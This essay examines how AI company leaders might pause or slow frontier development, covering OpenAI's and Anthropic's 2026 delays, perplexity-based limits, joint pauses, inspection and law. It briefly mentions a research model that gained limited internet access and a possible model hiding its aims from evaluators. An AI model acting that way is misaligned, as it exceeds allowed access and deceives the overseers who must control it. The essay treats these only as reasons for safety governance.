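|---|---|---|---|
| Stop alone | The company's place in the race, if the stop lasts | The company's own models, and rivals' only by example | OpenAI, for eleven days |
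| Slow down alone | Part of the company's lead | How much safety work comes before its next model | Anthropic, by at least six weeks |
| Offer to stop if rivals do | Almost nothing until they accept | Every company that joins, if inspectors can check | Anthropic, in general terms |
| Ask for binding law | Lobbying now, compliance later | Every company in the country | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Leave | Pay, and influence inside the company | Public attention, and who does the work | Geoffrey Hinton, Jacob Coxon and others |

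### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its November document *Managing frontier AI risk*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. OpenAI had earlier stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before giving it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

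So a company in the middle of the race can stop its most advanced work for a while. An eleven-day stop is too short to show whether investors, staff and customers would tolerate a long one.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. According to WPXI, Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability work.

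The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reported the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run while its other research continues. The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Lifland's group expects it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

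In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest forecasting model to estimate how much a wait after each new AI model would delay superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers lose little during the wait because they carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If each day of waiting still added about two days of delay, companies would have to wait almost six months after every new model to delay superintelligence by one year.

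All these estimates depend on the same group's forecasts, so they don't confirm one another. They also measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives. Spending six weeks protecting the weights could prevent a theft even if it barely delayed dangerous AI. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which may matter more than when one training run begins.

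The blog Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. It believes that Anthropic did move the date, because the company's October prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it doubts that the delay cost much. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

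### What companies have promised about their rivals

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI said that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

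The Charter left OpenAI to decide which rivals deserved its help. OpenAI's founders started the company because they distrusted the leading lab at the time, and Altman now says it would be unacceptable for a single lab to keep the technology. He seems unlikely to declare that Anthropic deserves OpenAI's help.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards dangerous models need. Under the clause, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, tell the public, and check that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

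This makes the replacement argument company policy. The 2025 clause lets OpenAI take fewer precautions if a rival is careless, whereas under the Charter a careful rival's progress was a reason to stop. The conditions limit how far OpenAI could go. But if every developer adopted such a clause, one reckless release could lead all of them to lower their standards, and each could truthfully say that another developer had done so first.

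Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to halt development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic deleted that commitment on 24 February 2026, according to Live in the Future's *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own*. In early June, co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Quartz (2026) reported. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, they reasoned that a company stopping alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so a pause would have to cover well-resourced developers in several countries, under conditions that others could verify.

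Anthropic had thus replaced a promise it could keep by itself with a proposal that needed others to agree. The reasoning is respectable, but with the original promise, people could at least have seen whether Anthropic meant it. The Tech Trenches blogger called the June proposal "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals will always refuse. That criticism is fair, though Anthropic later delayed its own training without waiting for anyone else.

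### "We would stop"

In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. On the last, he added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects he would find out and stop if it couldn't.

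A change of belief is a poor trigger for stopping, because a leader can go on believing that safe AI is achievable through many bad surprises. The attack on Hugging Face persuaded Amodei that developers must slow down, but not that safe AI was out of reach. Somebody equally committed to the work could react the same way to one incident after another.

Anthropic could make the promise testable by naming in advance the findings that would count against it. These might include evidence that a model had hidden its aims from evaluators throughout training, or a failure by a stated date to replace the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic would also have to say who decides whether such a finding has occurred. It could start with the January deadline, by publishing what its alignment and security work must achieve before pretraining begins and letting its embedded evaluators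 report whether the work has achieved it.

### Limits tied to a measurement

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed something closer to a trigger. In the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he asked developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

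Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If he is using natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at that point. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

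He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to monitoring its written reasoning. The pause would then depend on something people can measure rather than on a leader's confidence.

The measure has serious gaps, and Pachocki lists several. Companies train and test on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's published numbers come from tests on its internal code, which rivals presumably can't use. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity, so a company could respect the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the plan doesn't settle how to measure the milestone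 or who would verify it.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Altman admitted on X that this was not a natural position for him: "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

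They named no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body, and in the same post they called it imperative to continue building smarter AI. OpenAI had already proposed a limit three and a half years earlier, also without saying where it should be. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) suggested that developers could collectively agree to cap how fast frontier capabilities grow each year.

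### Would they stop if everyone else did?

A conditional pause is a promise to stop or slow if named rivals do the same. It removes the fear of falling behind, so how a leader responds to the offer can help outsiders see which reasons matter to them.

A leader who builds only because rivals do should prefer that every company stop rather than that every company continue. They may still be tempted to sign an agreement to stop and secretly carry on, so it would need inspectors, but they have no reason to reject an agreement that inspectors can enforce. A leader who builds out of curiosity may prefer that everyone continue, because a joint stop would postpone the discoveries. So may a leader who is thinking of the patients who would die during the delay.

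Refusing a joint stop would therefore not prove that a leader had a bad motive. Saving patients is a serious reason to continue, but it would have to outweigh the danger by itself, because if rivals stopped too, the leader couldn't argue that they would create the danger anyway. A leader might also reject a permanent stop but accept one that ended when safety research reached a milestone, so anyone proposing a stop should state how long it would last. Curiosity is a weaker reason to refuse, since researchers could spend the pause studying existing models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

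The leaders' own statements go only part of the way towards an answer:

- **Hassabis** said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that society needs AI to develop more slowly, but that this "would require some coordination" (Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026)). In July he proposed a standards body that would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.
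- **Altman** says that pacing AI doesn't mean stopping it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, gave a reason that has nothing to do with rivals: the benefits are so great that stopping forever is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Amodei** said in January that companies can't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" are building the same technology at a similar pace. In September he listed four levels of agreement that governments might reach, from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses up to "full pacing, or even 'pause'", which he thought would be the hardest (Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).
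- **Musk** backed a 2023 open letter asking every developer to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In September 2026 he responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026).

Musk's support for the letter is the clearest endorsement of a joint pause, but he also launched xAI that year, and a new company gains when its more advanced competitors have to wait. Hassabis supports slowing down together, which falls short of stopping. Altman seems willing to accept limits but not a permanent stop.

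Amodei's position is the least clear. A verified pause that included China would address his worry about authoritarian states, but not his other two reasons for continuing. Mowshowitz, repeating a request by Scott Alexander, asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters, and suspects that Amodei would say no. If so, Amodei's argument would depend on the benefits of AI and his confidence that developers can control it, and Chinese competition would be an additional but unnecessary reason.

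Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects the whole approach, saying that every company has the incentive and the ability to move at whatever pace it needs to train its models safely. That view is optimistic, but if Meta can always choose a safe pace, it can't later claim that competitors forced it to go faster.

A leader can also agree to a joint pause without giving anything up, as long as everyone expects someone else to refuse. Actions that make an agreement more likely are better evidence that a leader means it, such as publishing terms, naming the rivals who would have to sign, or letting inspectors into their own company first. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress when it published its perplexity figures, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before any rival had agreed to do the same. Both companies gave something up, and both steps would make a joint pause easier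 to check.

### How a joint pause could work

*Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme in five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Companies resume only when they meet certain conditions.

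The industry lacks the third step. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Under this scheme, the attack might well have obliged Anthropic and Google to pause similar work along with OpenAI.

An agreement also has to work when someone tries to cheat. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares AI with nuclear testing. The 1963 test ban covered only explosions that other countries could detect from a distance, which meant those in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering users' questions. According to Live in the Future, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors 1,300 nuclear facilities for $418 million a year. That is about half a per cent of what Anthropic raised when it went public, so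 the main obstacle for AI is knowing what to look for rather than the cost of inspectors.

Max Hodak, who runs a company that makes brain implants, thinks the inspections would be worse than that. When Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause at a conference in November, Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*). This is a strong objection to a ban on all AI training, because anyone with a few chips could break it. A limit on only the largest training runs would affect far fewer organisations, and inspectors would need to monitor a small number of enormous data centres rather than everyone's computers.

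China would have to want the agreement too. The New Indian Express column describes a two-player model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In one outcome, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the player ahead pauses while the player behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, that sprint ends when the player behind fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The columnist complains that Amodei's September essay gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing. Limits on chips may still provide time, but a company leader who wants a joint stop has good reason to show China the evidence that frightened them.

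Someone also has to pause first, and Lifland's group recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, US developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Only a government could carry out the whole plan, but a company could help show that it was practical by pausing on its own.

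Some experts doubt that anyone can control the speed of AI. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, says people who believe they can are "just deluding themselves" (Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*). He may be right about the world as a whole, but leaders have some control over the speed of their own companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they postponed work they could have begun.

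### Asking for a law

A leader who fears being overtaken should find a binding law attractive, because it holds back competitors as well. In his November essay, Amodei proposed US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and broader limits on the pace of progress. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release, or its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He also wanted states to be free to impose stricter rules in most areas.

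Anthropic had been less demanding in private. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and it would have to convince a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead said two days later that the company would revise that part. Amodei's essay is more recent, so Anthropic may have changed its mind, but outsiders should compare what a company publishes with what its lobbyists ask for.

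OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national requirements. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international methods for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop" (Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, thinks existing liability law should come first.

New laws take time, and President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax. Amodei therefore wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, with a waiver from the antitrust rules that could make such cooperation illegal. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful labs in one country would then decide how fast everyone's technology may advance. A government could answer much of that objection by setting the limits itself and asking the companies only for technical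 advice.

Campaigning for a strict law is the easiest of the alternatives for a leader who is worried about rivals, because the company doesn't give up any of its lead until the law applies to everybody. It is harder for a leader who mainly wants to keep building, because the law might pass and could restrict that work.

### Leaving or staying

Most employees can't pause a training run or negotiate with another company, but they can decide whether to keep working on training runs. In an October 2026 letter, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave frontier developers. He had just briefed the United Nations Security Council, where Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. Altman told the council, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio replied in the letter that the heads of the big labs don't act like people who believe they have a choice. He thinks no company is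 ready to build advanced AI safely, and that the United States and China aren't either.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluation group METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that if former colleagues stop, less conscientious people may take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

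Benton believes engineers can build the tools to manage the pace of AI, but doubts politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton therefore wants companies to report incidents and near-misses, reveal how close they are to recursive self-improvement, and submit to independent checks. Moving to METR is a way to work on that lack of visibility, though evaluators still depend on the companies for access.

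Unlike Rotblat, who had to hide his reasons for leaving Los Alamos, Coxon could warn the public. But resignations attract less attention as they become more common, and the twentieth may attract very little. By then, the company may have lost many of the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

Those who stay can use their position, as staff did in their July letter on pacing AI. According to Fortune (2026), they asked for ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which carried weight because the people who build the technology had signed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many of them signed partly because it asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown. Asking only for preparations is also the letter's weakness, because a company can endorse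 them without changing its plans.

The case for staying is strongest for someone who can prevent harm that a replacement would allow, such as a safety researcher with the standing to delay a release. It is weaker for someone who mainly makes the next model more capable. Either could drift into staying whatever happens, just as a chief executive could. One precaution is to write down now which event would be a reason to leave, and to give a copy to someone outside the company.
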